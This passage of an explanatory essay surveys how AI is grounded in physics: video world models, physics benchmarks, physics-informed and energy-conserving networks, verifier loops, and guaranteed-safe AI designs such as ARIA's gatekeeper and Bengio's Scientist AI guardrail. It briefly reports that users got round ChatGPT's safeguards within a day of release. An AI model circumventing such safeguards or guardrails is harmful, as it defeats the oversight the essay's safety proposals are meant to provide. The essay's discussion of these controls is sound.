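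In one of the laboratories, the researchers also planned with Cosmos, NVIDIA's model for generating video. Cosmos took about four minutes to choose each action and completed none of the pick-and-place attempts. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action, which is still too slow for a robot arm to catch a slipping cup.

Later work has improved parts of this system. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia and colleagues, 2026) changed the training so that the encodings keep more local detail, and reported a grasping rate 20 percentage points higher on real robots. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trained the encoder and predictor together from raw images with only two terms in the objective, the prediction error and a LeJEPA-style penalty. The model has about 15 million parameters, small enough to train on one graphics processor in a few hours. On simulated tasks, it planned up to 48 times faster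 than world models built on large pretrained encoders. VL-JEPA, from December 2025, extends the idea to questions about images and, according to LeMagIT, matched somewhat larger models with about a third of the decoding operations. None of this work has yet produced a robot that handles unfamiliar objects reliably.

### Models that generate the video

Other developers build models that do predict the pixels, generating video that responds to a user's actions so that a person can move through an invented scene. The best known are Google DeepMind's Genie models. The first, from 2024, learned from tens of thousands of hours of recorded computer games without any record of which buttons the players had pressed. For each pair of successive frames, one part of the model chose one of eight codes, and another part predicted the second frame from that code and the earlier frames. The codes that most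 helped prediction turned out to correspond to actions such as moving left or jumping, so a person could then play by choosing codes. Genie 3, from August 2025, generates 24 frames per second in real time and keeps a scene consistent for a few minutes.

Generated video has practical advantages over a JEPA's encodings. People can see mistakes in it, and other systems can practice on it. There is also a great deal of video to learn from. Runway, which started as a video-generation company, first trains on video and then adapts the model to particular robots, because it reasons that robot data are scarce while video is practically unlimited. Its co-chief executive explains this approach in *Runway*, a company-sponsored essay co-written by Germanidis.

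Inc. Russia reports that the startup Odyssey trained its model Odyssey-3 on internet video with descriptions of events, recordings of computer games with the players' key presses, and output from physics simulators. To control a robot, developers connect the model to a separate controller that translates its predictions into commands. Odyssey says that a few dozen hours of demonstrations were enough for several robot arms, and that the arms corrected failed grasps although the demonstrations contained no failed grasps. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed this. The game recordings show the model actions and their consequences, but the consequences follow the rules of the game, where a car may survive a fall that would wreck a real one.

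### Whether video models follow physics

Video that looks right can still be physically wrong, and with ordinary footage it is hard to know whether a model has learned a physical rule or is recalling similar footage. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by simulating all the training data, which showed balls moving at constant speed, colliding or falling along a parabola. They trained video models of several sizes on 30,000 to 3 million clips, then compared the balls' speeds in the generated videos with the correct speeds.

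For speeds and sizes within the training range, more data and larger models reduced the error to almost nothing. Outside that range, the errors were roughly ten times larger or more, and scaling didn't help. Models trained only on fast balls tended to speed up a slow one. If the training clips contained balls of one colour and squares of another, a ball in the squares' colour could turn into a square. The models seemed to continue the most similar clip they had seen, matching colour first, then size, speed and shape.

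The models did better on new combinations of familiar objects. In scenes with several kinds of object, raising the number of training combinations from 6 to 60 reduced the share of physically abnormal videos on unseen combinations from 67% to 10%. This matters for judging commercial models because the internet contains an enormous range of combinations. However, the models tested were small and trained only on simple shapes, so their failures outside the training range don't necessarily apply to a model trained on videos of millions of real objects.

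Physics-IQ tests such models on real events. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 scenes, such as a ball rolling into a row of dominoes, each twice from three angles. A model is given the start of a scene and generates the next five seconds. The score measures where, when and how much things move compared with the real footage. Two real takes of a scene differ slightly, so a score of 100 means the generated video matches one take as closely as the other take does. In early 2025 the best model scored below 30. OpenAI's Sora scored only about 10, although its clips were the hardest to tell from real ones.

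Scores have risen a lot since then, even allowing for a change in the benchmark's version. On the newer version, Physics-IQ Verified, the larger model in the Odyssey-3 family scored 66.1 in the autumn of 2026, less than two years later. That score came from a single run in which a selection method picked one of eight generated videos for each task, whereas the benchmark's rules call for four runs with a standard deviation. Inc. Russia, citing the company's own figures, reports an average of 63.37 over four runs without the selection. The improvement doesn't contradict the experiment with the balls, because nobody controls what a commercial model is trained on, and broader training footage would raise the score even if the model still worked by resemblance.

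A JEPA produces no video to score, but its prediction error can serve as a measure of surprise. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier V-JEPA on pairs of clips in which one clip showed something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. On the IntPhys test set, the model's prediction error was higher for the impossible clip in 98% of pairs, while a pixel-predicting model and several vision-language models did little better than chance. This supports LeCun's case for predicting encodings. But later in 2025, on IntPhys 2, which uses more complex and realistic scenes, V-JEPA 2 and most other models were close to chance, while people were almost always right. Detecting that an object has vanished is also a much simpler task than predicting the load at which a bracket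 yields.

### Footage shows motion but not force

Karcini and colleagues, some of whom work for the robotics company Motoniq.ai, argue that this whole line of work has a bottleneck because videos seldom include the forces involved in a task or the commands a robot would need to do it. Videos do show what someone is trying to do, how objects move and whether the attempt succeeds. In their notation, a video supplies the observations o_1, …, o_T without the actions a_1, …, a_T.

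A film of a sliding object may not show how much force it takes to move it. Suppose two blocks on a table look the same, but one weighs 1 kg and the other 10 kg, and the coefficient of friction μ is 0.3 for both. A block that slides freely slows down at a rate of μg, whatever its mass. If both blocks are launched at 1 metre per second, each stops after 17 cm, and the two films are identical. But it takes a pull of about 3 newtons to keep the light block moving and about 29 to keep the heavy one moving. A robot that had only watched such films wouldn't know how hard to pull, however many it had seen.

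Footage of a collision would help. If a ball of known mass hit each block, the heavy one would move off more slowly, and a model could work out the ratio of the masses. So video carries some information about forces if it shows the right events. As with the fan, acting is the more direct way to find out, and one pull with a force sensor is enough.

Inferring actions from video, as Genie does, solves only part of the problem. A code for "the block moves right" describes a change in the picture, and the same code applies to both blocks. To turn it into motor commands, developers still need data from the robot that will pull the block. V-JEPA 2 suggests that they may need little of it, since it trained on more than 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot recordings. But those recordings consisted of images and the positions of the arm and gripper, without the force at the fingertips, so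 they are enough for moving a cup but probably not for tightening a bolt.

Some datasets do include force. RH20T, described by Karcini and colleagues, holds over 110,000 sequences of robots handling objects, with video, force, sound and the robot's actions. Such data answer the objection in principle, but they are expensive to collect. A robot has to perform each sequence physically, the actions apply to one particular body, and failures can damage the robot or its surroundings. Yet a model needs examples of failure most of all if it is to learn physical limits. For a model to learn from experience the load at which a 12 mm bracket yields, for example, somebody has to load real brackets until they bend. A simulator can generate any number of these failures for almost nothing, but it computes the forces from equations that people have given it.

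## The view that known physical laws should be built in

Engineers can also build a simulator's equations into the learning system itself. They have known the law of the spring and the conservation of mass for centuries. On this view, a model shouldn't have to learn such laws from data, and its outputs shouldn't be able to break them.

The argument is strongest where data are scarce. A workshop might be able to run bending tests on only ten brackets, and a flexible network can fit ten results in countless ways, most of which violate the equations of elasticity. If the training method rules those out, the network can learn more from the ten tests. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017) made this case in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* for systems that are expensive to measure. A known law narrows the possible solutions, for example by excluding any fluid flow that creates or destroys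 mass.

A developer can either penalise violations during training or design the model so that it cannot commit them.

### Penalising violations

Raissi and his co-authors introduced the physics-informed neural network, which uses a penalty. Take a mass m on a spring of stiffness k. Its position x obeys m·x″ + k·x = 0, where x″ is the acceleration. The network receives a time t and outputs a predicted position x̂(t). Software can differentiate this output exactly, which gives the residual

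r(t) = m·x̂″(t) + k·x̂(t).

The residual is zero wherever the prediction satisfies the law. Training then minimises

L = (1/N) Σ (x̂(t_i) − x_i)² + λ · (1/M) Σ r(t_j)².

The first sum compares the prediction with N measurements. The second runs over M other times, called collocation points, which need no measurements because the right value of the residual is always zero. The weight λ sets how much a violation adds to the loss. Raissi and his co-authors added the two terms without weighting them, which is equivalent to λ = 1.

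Their first test was Burgers' equation, a simplified description of a fluid in which a smooth wave steepens into a sharp front. The network received only 100 data points, all from the starting state and the edges. With 10,000 collocation points and about a minute of training, it reproduced the whole solution with an error of 0.07%. With the same data, the error varied erratically with the number of collocation points. It was 6.6% for 2,000 points, 27% for 4,000 and 0.07% for 7,000. Raissi and colleagues acknowledged that no theory guarantees that training finds the lowest possible loss.

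Even a very small penalty doesn't guarantee that the prediction obeys the law. If m = k = 1 and the mass is released from x = 1, its position should follow cos t forever. Suppose the network's curve instead loses 1% of its amplitude per unit of time. The residual never exceeds 0.02, and its average square over 100 units of time is less than 0.0001. But over those 100 units, or about 16 swings, the predicted mass loses 86% of its energy.

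The prediction can also go wrong between collocation points. Suppose all the measurements come from the first swing. The network's curve could follow cos t during that swing, then drop to zero between two collocation points and stay there. A mass at rest in the middle also satisfies the equation, so the loss is zero even though the predicted mass has stopped for no reason. *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (2026) attributes the method's well-known failures to this kind of overfitting, in which the residual is small at the collocation points and large elsewhere. It adds a penalty on the gradient, which makes it harder for the residual to be small at one point and large right beside it.

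Earlier work attributed failures to the training process. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, found that the penalty can make the loss very hard to minimise, even for a network large enough to represent the right answer. They had more success when they started with an easy version of the equation and made it harder in stages, which for the spring could mean starting with a soft one and making it stiffer. *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in physics-informed neural networks* (2020) traced failures to stiffness in training, where some parts of the solution change so much faster than others that progress stalls. Its fixes improved accuracy by a factor of 50 to 100 on a range of problems.

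The final loss is a clue to which explanation applies. If it is still high, training hasn't minimised it, and a better training schedule may help. If it is close to zero and the solution is wrong, a better optimiser can't help, because the wrong answer also has a low loss. In practice, an engineer often doesn't know the right answer and sees only the low loss.

### Making violations impossible

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, put conservation of energy into the structure of the model. Their network takes a position q and a momentum p and outputs a single number H, which plays the role of the energy. The motion then follows from Hamilton's equations, the nineteenth-century form of mechanics on which the method relies:

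dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

Along this motion, H changes at the rate

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

The two terms cancel no matter which function the network has learned, so a badly trained network conserves its own H as strictly as a good one, apart from small numerical errors. Whether H resembles the real energy still depends on the data.

Greydanus and his co-authors trained the Hamiltonian network on 25 short, noisy trajectories of the mass on a spring, and trained an ordinary network on the same data to output the rates of change directly. Both had similar test errors on individual data points. But when the researchers ran the two models forward, the ordinary network's trajectory slowly spiralled inwards, as if the spring had friction, while the Hamiltonian network's stayed on a closed loop. The test error was a poor predictor of this difference because tiny errors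 in the same direction add up over a long simulation. For two bodies orbiting each other, the Hamiltonian network's energy error was several orders of magnitude smaller than the ordinary network's.

Designers can also build in symmetries. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, and neither does swapping two identical atoms. A network that receives only the distances between atoms must give the same energy for every orientation, because rotation leaves the distances unchanged. More elaborate networks, called equivariant networks, also process directions and are built so that rotating the molecule rotates the predicted forces with it.

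The usual way to build energy conservation into a model of atoms is to have it predict one energy E for the whole arrangement and compute the force on each atom as F = −∇E. Each force then points in the direction that lowers E fastest. A model that predicts each force separately may produce forces that are not the negative gradient of any energy function.

### How a force can create energy

Consider a particle in a plane and the force field F = (−ky, kx), with k greater than zero. Let the particle travel anticlockwise round a circle of radius 1. At angle t it is at (cos t, sin t), where the force is (−k sin t, k cos t). This force has strength k and points exactly along the direction of travel. The circle is 2π long, so the work done in one trip is

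W = k × 2π = 2πk.

The particle returns to its starting point with 2πk more energy, and every further trip adds the same amount. This could not happen if the force came from an energy function, because E has only one value at the starting point.

The derivatives alone show the problem. In this field ∂F_x/∂y = −k, while ∂F_y/∂x = k. If the force were −∇E, the two would be equal, since both would be −∂²E/∂x∂y. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) gives the general condition that the derivatives must match in this way for every pair of atomic coordinates. A model that predicts forces directly can satisfy this condition if the designer adds a suitable constraint, but ordinary training on forces doesn't ensure it.

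A small component of this kind can ruin a simulation. Suppose a particle of mass 1 circles at radius 1 on a spring of stiffness 1, so that its total energy is 1. A model predicts the spring force correctly but adds the field above with k = 0.01, a 1% error in the force. The particle's energy grows by about 6% on the first trip and has doubled after 11 trips. If the model had instead made the spring 1% too stiff, a force error of the same size, the particle would have circled about 0.5% too fast, but its energy would have stayed constant.

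### Models that predict atomic forces directly

This difference matters in practice to chemists and materials scientists, who train networks on quantum-mechanical calculations and then use them in molecular dynamics, where a program computes the forces on all the atoms, moves them a tiny step and repeats this millions of times. Computing forces from an energy takes two to three times as long as predicting them directly. According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), direct models sometimes also score better on benchmarks, plausibly because they can fit the forces without having to match an energy.

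Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, examined the drawbacks of this faster approach. They trained two versions of the same architecture on liquid water, one that computed forces from an energy and one that predicted them directly, and also tested several general-purpose models. One test moved a single water molecule through a closed loop of rotations and distortions and added up the work done. Another simulated isolated water, whose temperature should only fluctuate around its starting value.

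| | Forces from an energy | Direct forces |
|---|---|---|
| Average force error (meV/Å) | 19.4 | 24.8 |
| Work round the closed loop (meV) | 0 | 132 |
| Heating of isolated water | none | about 7 °C per picosecond |
| Time per simulation step (ms) | 19.4 | 8.6 |

The water heated by 7 degrees per picosecond, which is a trillionth of a second. Simulations often cover a nanosecond, or 1,000 picoseconds, and at this rate the water would gain 7,000 degrees. Simulations with ORB, a widely used general-purpose direct model, heated up ten times faster. Yet the violation in the custom-trained direct model looked negligible by the derivative test, since the part of its derivatives that failed to match was only 0.4% of the whole.

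The usual remedy for an unstable temperature is a thermostat, an algorithm that adds or removes energy during the simulation. A strong thermostat that acted on each atom held the direct model at the right temperature, but it slowed the molecules' movement about fivefold. The extra simulation steps this required erased the model's speed advantage. A gentler thermostat that acted on the total energy kept the average temperature within 0.3 degrees of the target, but the oxygen atoms were about 10 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms about 4 degrees too cold. With ORB, the oxygen atoms were 70 degrees too cold.

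Bigi and colleagues proposed a compromise that uses both kinds of force. The simulation takes most steps with the direct forces. At every eighth step it also computes the forces from the energy and uses the difference to correct the atoms' velocities. This took about 20% longer than using direct forces alone, and the results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully energy-conserving simulation. Combining the two also saves training time, because developers can first train a model to predict forces directly and then fine-tune it to derive them from an energy.

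### What work in 2026 added

Gouraud, Cattin and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping*, took the compromise further. They trained a small direct-force model, with about 290,000 parameters, to imitate an energy-conserving one with 9.5 million. The small model handles the frequent steps and the large one corrects it. They still built some physics into the small model, so its forces rotate with the molecule and always sum to zero. Simulations ran 15 to 30% faster than in their earlier scheme, in which the small model also conserved energy. With another large model, MACE-OFF23, the method ran simulations 3.7 to 5.6 times as fast as using the large model for every step.

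A model that derives forces from an energy can still fail to conserve energy if the energy it predicts isn't smooth. Some models consider only a fixed number of each atom's nearest neighbours, so the predicted energy can jump when one atom replaces another on that list, and the forces don't account for the jump. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) ran 100-picosecond simulations with such a model and found that it failed to conserve energy, while a version with a smooth neighbour list conserved it. In the controlled comparisons of *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026), however, the way the model cut off distant atoms mattered less than whether training had run to convergence, so the importance of smoothing probably depends on the model.

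These results make it worth testing each model instead of trusting its design or its force error. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) proposes a quick test that moves one atom back and forth along a bond and compares the predicted force with the slope of the predicted energy. In a demonstration with two atoms, two artificial models had identical force errors, but the one whose forces matched its energy scored 1.00 and the other scored 0.43. The two models also had the same forces, so atoms would move identically under both in a simulation. The test therefore detects disagreement between a model's two outputs, not whether its forces create energy. To check for created energy, *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* recommends measuring the work around closed loops and the energy drift in a simulation.

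### Whether large models can learn the constraint instead

The history of AI gives some reason to expect that large models will learn from data what designers used to build in. This has partly happened for rotations. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained a model with 730 million parameters and no built-in rotational symmetry. It scored 0.924 on a benchmark for finding stable materials, against 0.925 for the best open equivariant model, and had the lowest error of the models compared on thermal conductivity. The researchers averaged its predictions over a set of rotations to restore most of the symmetry, but this made little difference on most measures.

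They also explain why some constraints are easier to learn than others. A developer can teach a symmetry by showing the model transformed copies of each example, and they estimate how many copies each symmetry would need. Mirror images need only two versions. Rotations need about 20,000, which is feasible because a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations. Teaching the model that the order of 30 neighbouring atoms doesn't matter would take 30! copies (about 3 × 10³²), so almost everyone builds that symmetry into the model.

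Transformed copies of training examples can't teach a model energy conservation, because it is a condition on how the forces change when the atoms move, which no transformed copy shows. Checking the derivatives of the forces during training would be possible in principle but would take too much compute. A model that predicts forces directly therefore has to learn the condition from examples that happen to have similar atomic positions.

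The results fit this explanation. The direct-force version of the same large model correctly identified whether materials were stable 97.6% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the energy-based version, but its error on thermal conductivity was about 65% higher. Thermal conductivity depends on how forces change under small displacements, which is where the missing constraint matters. Bigi and colleagues conclude that direct forces work best for pretraining, or combined with forces derived from an energy.

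Predicting forces directly may be enough for some tasks. In structure relaxation, a program follows the forces until the atoms settle, so energy errors have less time to build up. *ADAPT* (2025) questions whether this task needs strict energy conservation, and reports that its direct-force model relaxed structures better than a leading energy-conserving one. Accuracy seems to be decisive, since in the earlier water experiments a crude direct model never settled, while the accurate one reached nearly the same structure as its energy-based counterpart.

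The evidence on rotations is more mixed than the large model's success suggests. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) compared how several architectures improved with more data, parameters and computing power. The advantage of built-in symmetry grew with scale, though one would expect it to shrink if large models simply learned the symmetry. The 730-million-parameter model shows that a developer can get top results without the constraint, but it needed more passes through the data than comparable equivariant models. Each pass took less computation, which made up for much of the difference. The choice for rotations therefore seems to depend on computation, whereas a long simulation at constant energy needs forces that derive from an energy.

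### When the built-in law is incomplete

A constraint does harm if the real system doesn't obey it. The decaying curve that was wrong for the ideal spring is correct for a spring with a little friction, whose equation is x″ + 0.02x′ + x = 0, where x′ is the velocity. A network penalized heavily for violating the frictionless equation would fit that equation even when measurements show the decay. Greydanus and his co-authors had this problem with recordings of a real pendulum, which gradually lost energy to friction while their network kept the energy roughly constant. They call this a fundamental limitation and say that friction would need a separate model.

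One answer is to fix the form of the law and learn the numbers in it. *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part II)* (Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis, 2017) extended the authors' method to discovering equations from data. For the spring, the developer would write the law as x″ + c·x′ + k·x = 0 and let training adjust c and k along with the network. With enough data, c should come out near 0.02. This works only if the developer includes the right kind of term. Dry friction, as between two sliding blocks, has a constant strength, so the swings shrink by the same distance each time instead of by the same percentage. No single value of c reproduces that pattern.

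Developers can also choose a constraint that assumes less. Three general biases were enough for a transformer trained on orbits to recover Newtonian force. The energy-based models of atoms assume only that some energy function exists and learn its shape from data. They can still perfectly conserve an energy that is wrong, because the quantum calculations they are trained on contain approximations. In the 2024 water tests, Bigi and colleagues noted that the approximation behind ORB's training data gives liquid water far too much structure, while the one behind their own models agrees well with experiment. Developers can detect this difference by comparing the results with measurements of real water, but not by checking whether energy is conserved.

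## The view that the check should stand outside the model

Researchers can test a model's answers, however it arrived at them, by comparing its simulation with measurements of real water. Some would ground AI systems mainly through tests like this. They think a system doesn't need a faithful model of the physical world if something outside it catches its wrong answers.

This idea has a forerunner in robotics. In the 1980s many mobile robots built an internal map, planned a route on it and then moved. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, the MIT roboticist Brooks (1991) described robots that had no central map. Each ran simple processes in parallel that connected its sensors to its movement. One process, for example, steered the robot away from obstacles, and another made it wander. These robots operated in ordinary offices without supervision. If somebody moved a chair, the robot had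 no map to correct and sensed the chair in its new place.

In a second paper that year, *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) summed up the principle as "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot can look instead of remembering. Brooks objected to the itemised, objective model of the world that AI researchers assumed every intelligent system must have, but not to every kind of internal state.

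Trying a proposal and observing the result works well when mistakes do little harm, as when a robot bumps into a chair. It works badly for a bracket above a doorway, which could fall on someone, and no sensor can show today what ten years of vibration will do. So engineers check the proposal with a formula, a simulator or a test rig before putting it to use. A formula or a simulator is itself a model, so this version of the view moves the world model from the system that makes the proposal to the check.

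*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposed studying complete agents in real software environments, such as operating systems and databases. An agent can easily observe its surroundings there, even when its task is complicated. If it deletes the wrong file in a test copy, it does no damage and can inspect the result at once.

### Proposing and checking

Suppose the workshop wants the stress in its bracket to stay below 125 megapascals, half the yield limit. A language model proposes a thickness of 12 mm. The verifier, which here applies the stress formula, calculates 250 megapascals and rejects the proposal. The system can use that verdict in several ways.

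It can filter. The model generates more proposals, and the workshop sees only one that passed.

It can also return the verdict to the model so that the proposal can be revised. Stress falls with the square of the thickness, so halving the stress takes a plate √2 times as thick, or 17 mm. At 17 mm the stress is just under 125 megapascals, and the proposal passes. A verdict with numbers is more useful here than a bare rejection, which wouldn't show how much thicker the plate needs to be.

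A developer can also use a verifier's result as a reward in reinforcement learning, which has a lasting effect on the model even if nobody runs the verifier afterwards. Developers use verifiers to screen generated training data too, which is one proposed remedy for model collapse.

How much a filter helps depends on the proposals as well as the check. Let p be the share of proposals that are sound, t the share of sound ones that pass, and f the share of unsound ones that pass by mistake. Among the proposals that pass, the share that is sound is

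p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

Suppose a check passes every sound design and 5% of unsound ones. If 200 of 1,000 proposed designs are sound, 240 pass, and 83% of those are sound. If only 10 of 1,000 are sound, about 60 pass, and only 17% of those are sound. So a system can work without a faithful model of the world, but it still needs to propose sound designs fairly often unless the check makes almost no mistakes.

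The loop is most attractive where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Mathematics is the clearest case, because the program Lean 4 can check every step of a formal proof. Amazon Science's *Real-world grounding in agentic AI* (2026) describes Hilbert, a system that breaks a theorem into smaller goals and uses such a checker's feedback on each. It reports that Hilbert achieved a 422% improvement over the best publicly available model built for formal proofs. But nobody can fully check a three-month weather forecast until the three months have passed.

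### Learning when to call a simulator

A simulator can take minutes or hours to run, so calling it for every question would be wasteful. In *Adapting While Learning*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2024) at Tsinghua University and the University of California, San Diego, trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to decide when a call is worthwhile. They used questions on moving bodies, heat flow, climate, epidemics and mathematics.

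The training has two parts:

1. The researchers give the model a correct sequence of tool calls for each question and have it write a solution from the results. They then train it to produce that solution without the tools.
2. They sample several unaided answers to each question. If enough are right, the question counts as easy, and the model goes on learning to answer it directly. If not, they train the model to make the tool calls instead.

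They scored the decision by averaging the share of easy questions that the model answered directly and the share of hard ones on which it used a tool. A model that always calls the tool gets 0% on the easy questions and 100% on the hard ones, so it scores 50%.

| Llama-3.1-8B, average over six datasets | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without tools | 30.2% | 59.3% |
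| Correct answers when the model chooses | 56.2% | 66.1% |
| Score for choosing when to use tools | 51.2% | 63.9% |

Amazon Science's claim of 29% higher accuracy corresponds to the first row, where neither version used a tool. Most of that gain therefore comes from learning what the tools had computed. Letting the trained model call the tools added about 7 percentage points, and its choices were still closer to chance than to perfect. On open-ended tasks, training saved a lot of computing by cutting the average number of tool calls per question from 7.21 to 2.70 for climate and from 2.80 to 0.42 for epidemics.

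The trained model also beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on the four datasets that the researchers built, but those two models had to answer without tools. The simulators also supplied the answer keys for the datasets' multiple-choice questions, so a "correct" answer to one of these questions is one that agrees with the simulator. For climate and epidemics, the simulator was itself a surrogate, a model trained to replace a slower one.

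A model can have a good tool and still use it badly. When the researchers required the untrained model to use tools, it still got 38% of the questions on differential equations wrong, even though the answer key came from the same kind of solver. Most of these errors probably came from how the model called the solver or read the result.

Another way to decide when to check is to have the model estimate its own uncertainty. Amazon Science describes a method called UQ4CT that lets an agent stop or ask a person when its uncertainty passes a threshold. The method reduced calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by more than 25% on five benchmarks. Answers with uncertainty below the threshold would still go unchecked, including confident mistakes.

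### A weather agent that writes its own code

Zephyrus, also from San Diego, answers weather questions by writing Python programs (Varambally, Fisher and colleagues, *Zephyrus*, 2025). It has access to weather records from 1979 to 2022, a map tool, long-term averages, a learned forecasting model and a physics-based simulator. A server runs each program and returns the output or the error message.

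They compared two versions. One writes a complete program and reports its output, with up to 20 attempts to fix errors. The other works in steps. After each step, it judges whether the result is scientifically plausible and decides what to do next.

On 2,230 questions, GPT-5-Mini got 17% right from text alone, 58.5% with the single program and 61.2% with the stepwise version. The first gain is large mainly because the text-only model had no weather data to consult. The loop of looking and revising in the stepwise version added only 0.8 to 2.7 points with the three OpenAI models. With Qwen3-30B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the stepwise version did worse than the single program.

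A likely reason for the small gain is that the check isn't really outside the model. Amazon Science describes the agent as revising its reasoning when a verifier flags an output as implausible, but in the system Varambally and colleagues describe, the language model that wrote the program also judges whether its output is plausible. Only the server is independent, and it can report that a program crashed but not that the program averaged the wrong months.

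Depending on the model, the agents got 76 to 91% of easy questions right, but only 14 to 38% of hard ones, which included detecting extreme events and writing forecasts. All of them failed completely at global climate outlooks for the next three months. So good data and working code were not enough for questions that required meteorological judgement.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that AI in safety-critical roles should come with a quantitative guarantee, not just checks on individual answers. They compare this to the strict standards that aircraft and nuclear plants must meet. Tests can reveal failures, but passing them doesn't show that none remain. For example, testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper also notes that about a quarter of the bridges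 built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Their proposal has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that the system meets the specification according to the world model

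The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should also be conservative, allowing for more outcomes than can really happen.

Take a driverless cart that carries steel plates towards a wall. The specification is that it must never come within 0.5 metres of the wall. In the world model, the brakes respond after a delay τ of up to 0.2 seconds and then slow the cart at a rate a between 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second squared, depending on the load and the floor. At speed v, the cart needs a distance of

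d = vτ + v²/(2a)

to stop. An AI system proposes to drive at 2 metres per second and brake 2 metres from the wall. The verifier looks for the worst case, which is the longest delay with the weakest braking. There d = 0.4 + 1.33 = 1.73 metres, so the cart stops 0.27 metres from the wall. The verifier rejects the plan and returns this case as a counterexample.

The system then proposes 1.5 metres per second. The worst case is now 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05 metres, which leaves 0.95 metres. A longer delay always increases d, and stronger braking always reduces it, so this one calculation covers every combination in the two ranges, while a thousand test drives would cover only a thousand of them. The proof also holds however the AI system came up with the plan, even if it guessed.

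The cart's world model gives a range for the braking but no probabilities within it. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, and Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle it alongside ordinary probabilities. If the workshop knew that the braking falls outside this range on at most one trip in 10,000, it could guarantee that the chance of breaking the specification is at most 1 in 10,000 per trip, provided the rest of the model is right.

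A cart and a wall are easy to specify. Many people would want a specification that no human comes to harm, but that requires formal definitions of harm and of causing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither definition is easy to write in general, although theoretical proposals exist.

### Safeguarded AI and Scientist AI in 2026

The main attempt to build such a system is a programme that Dalrymple started at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the budget at £59 million. The original plan was to show that AI could control physical systems, such as power grids, under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that blocks any unverified output.

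In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was going to develop specialised AI for the job. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire most of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million for that work to tools for modelling and proof. By the end of April 2026, Dalrymple had handed the programme to Nora Ammann and become an adviser.

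In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity first and will end in late 2027. ARIA also dropped a planned second funding call for physical applications, though projects from the first call continue, including one that models supply chains for medicines. The programme has left power grids and industrial plants, which are the hardest test of its idea, for later.

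ARIA gives urgency and faster feedback as its reasons for starting with software. Software is also where a proof comes closest to describing the real system, because the code it covers is the code that runs. There is also a good precedent in an earlier American defence programme, where verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

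Ammann expects AI to do the difficult search for proofs while a small, trusted program checks them. One kind of proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases as the system moves. The slightly damped spring, with x″ + 0.02x′ + x = 0, has the function V = (x′² + x²)/2. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = x′x″ + xx′ = x′(−0.02x′ − x) + xx′ = −0.02x′²,

which is never positive. If the spring starts at rest at x = 1, V starts at 0.5 and can't rise, so the spring never swings beyond 1 in either direction. Checking this takes one line and no simulation. Finding such a function for a power grid with a neural network as its controller could be far harder, and this is the search that Ammann would give to AI.

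Yoshua Bengio, an author of the 2024 proposal, has since promoted a related design called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a system that would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, but would not pursue goals of its own. Its training objective would not depend on interacting with the real world, which is meant to keep it from becoming an agent. One intended use is as a guardrail that would estimate the probability that another system's planned action causes harm, and block the action if the estimate is too high.

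Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. No complete Scientist AI appears to have been publicly tested yet. Unlike a formal proof, this kind of guardrail could cover plans that nobody can write equations for. But its check is another learned model. If it learned from much the same text as the system it guards, the two could make the same mistakes, and f in the formula for filters would be high on exactly the plans that matter.

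### A proof about the model

Doubts about proofs of this kind are much older than the current proposals. In *The Limits of Correctness*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) recalled that an American early-warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack in October 1960 after its radar picked up the rising moon. Smith argued that a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification and the model behind it fit the world. James Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, went further and argued that proofs apply to abstract algorithms, whereas only experience can show what a physical machine will do. A group of computer scientists replied that people who verify programs don't make the claim he attacked.

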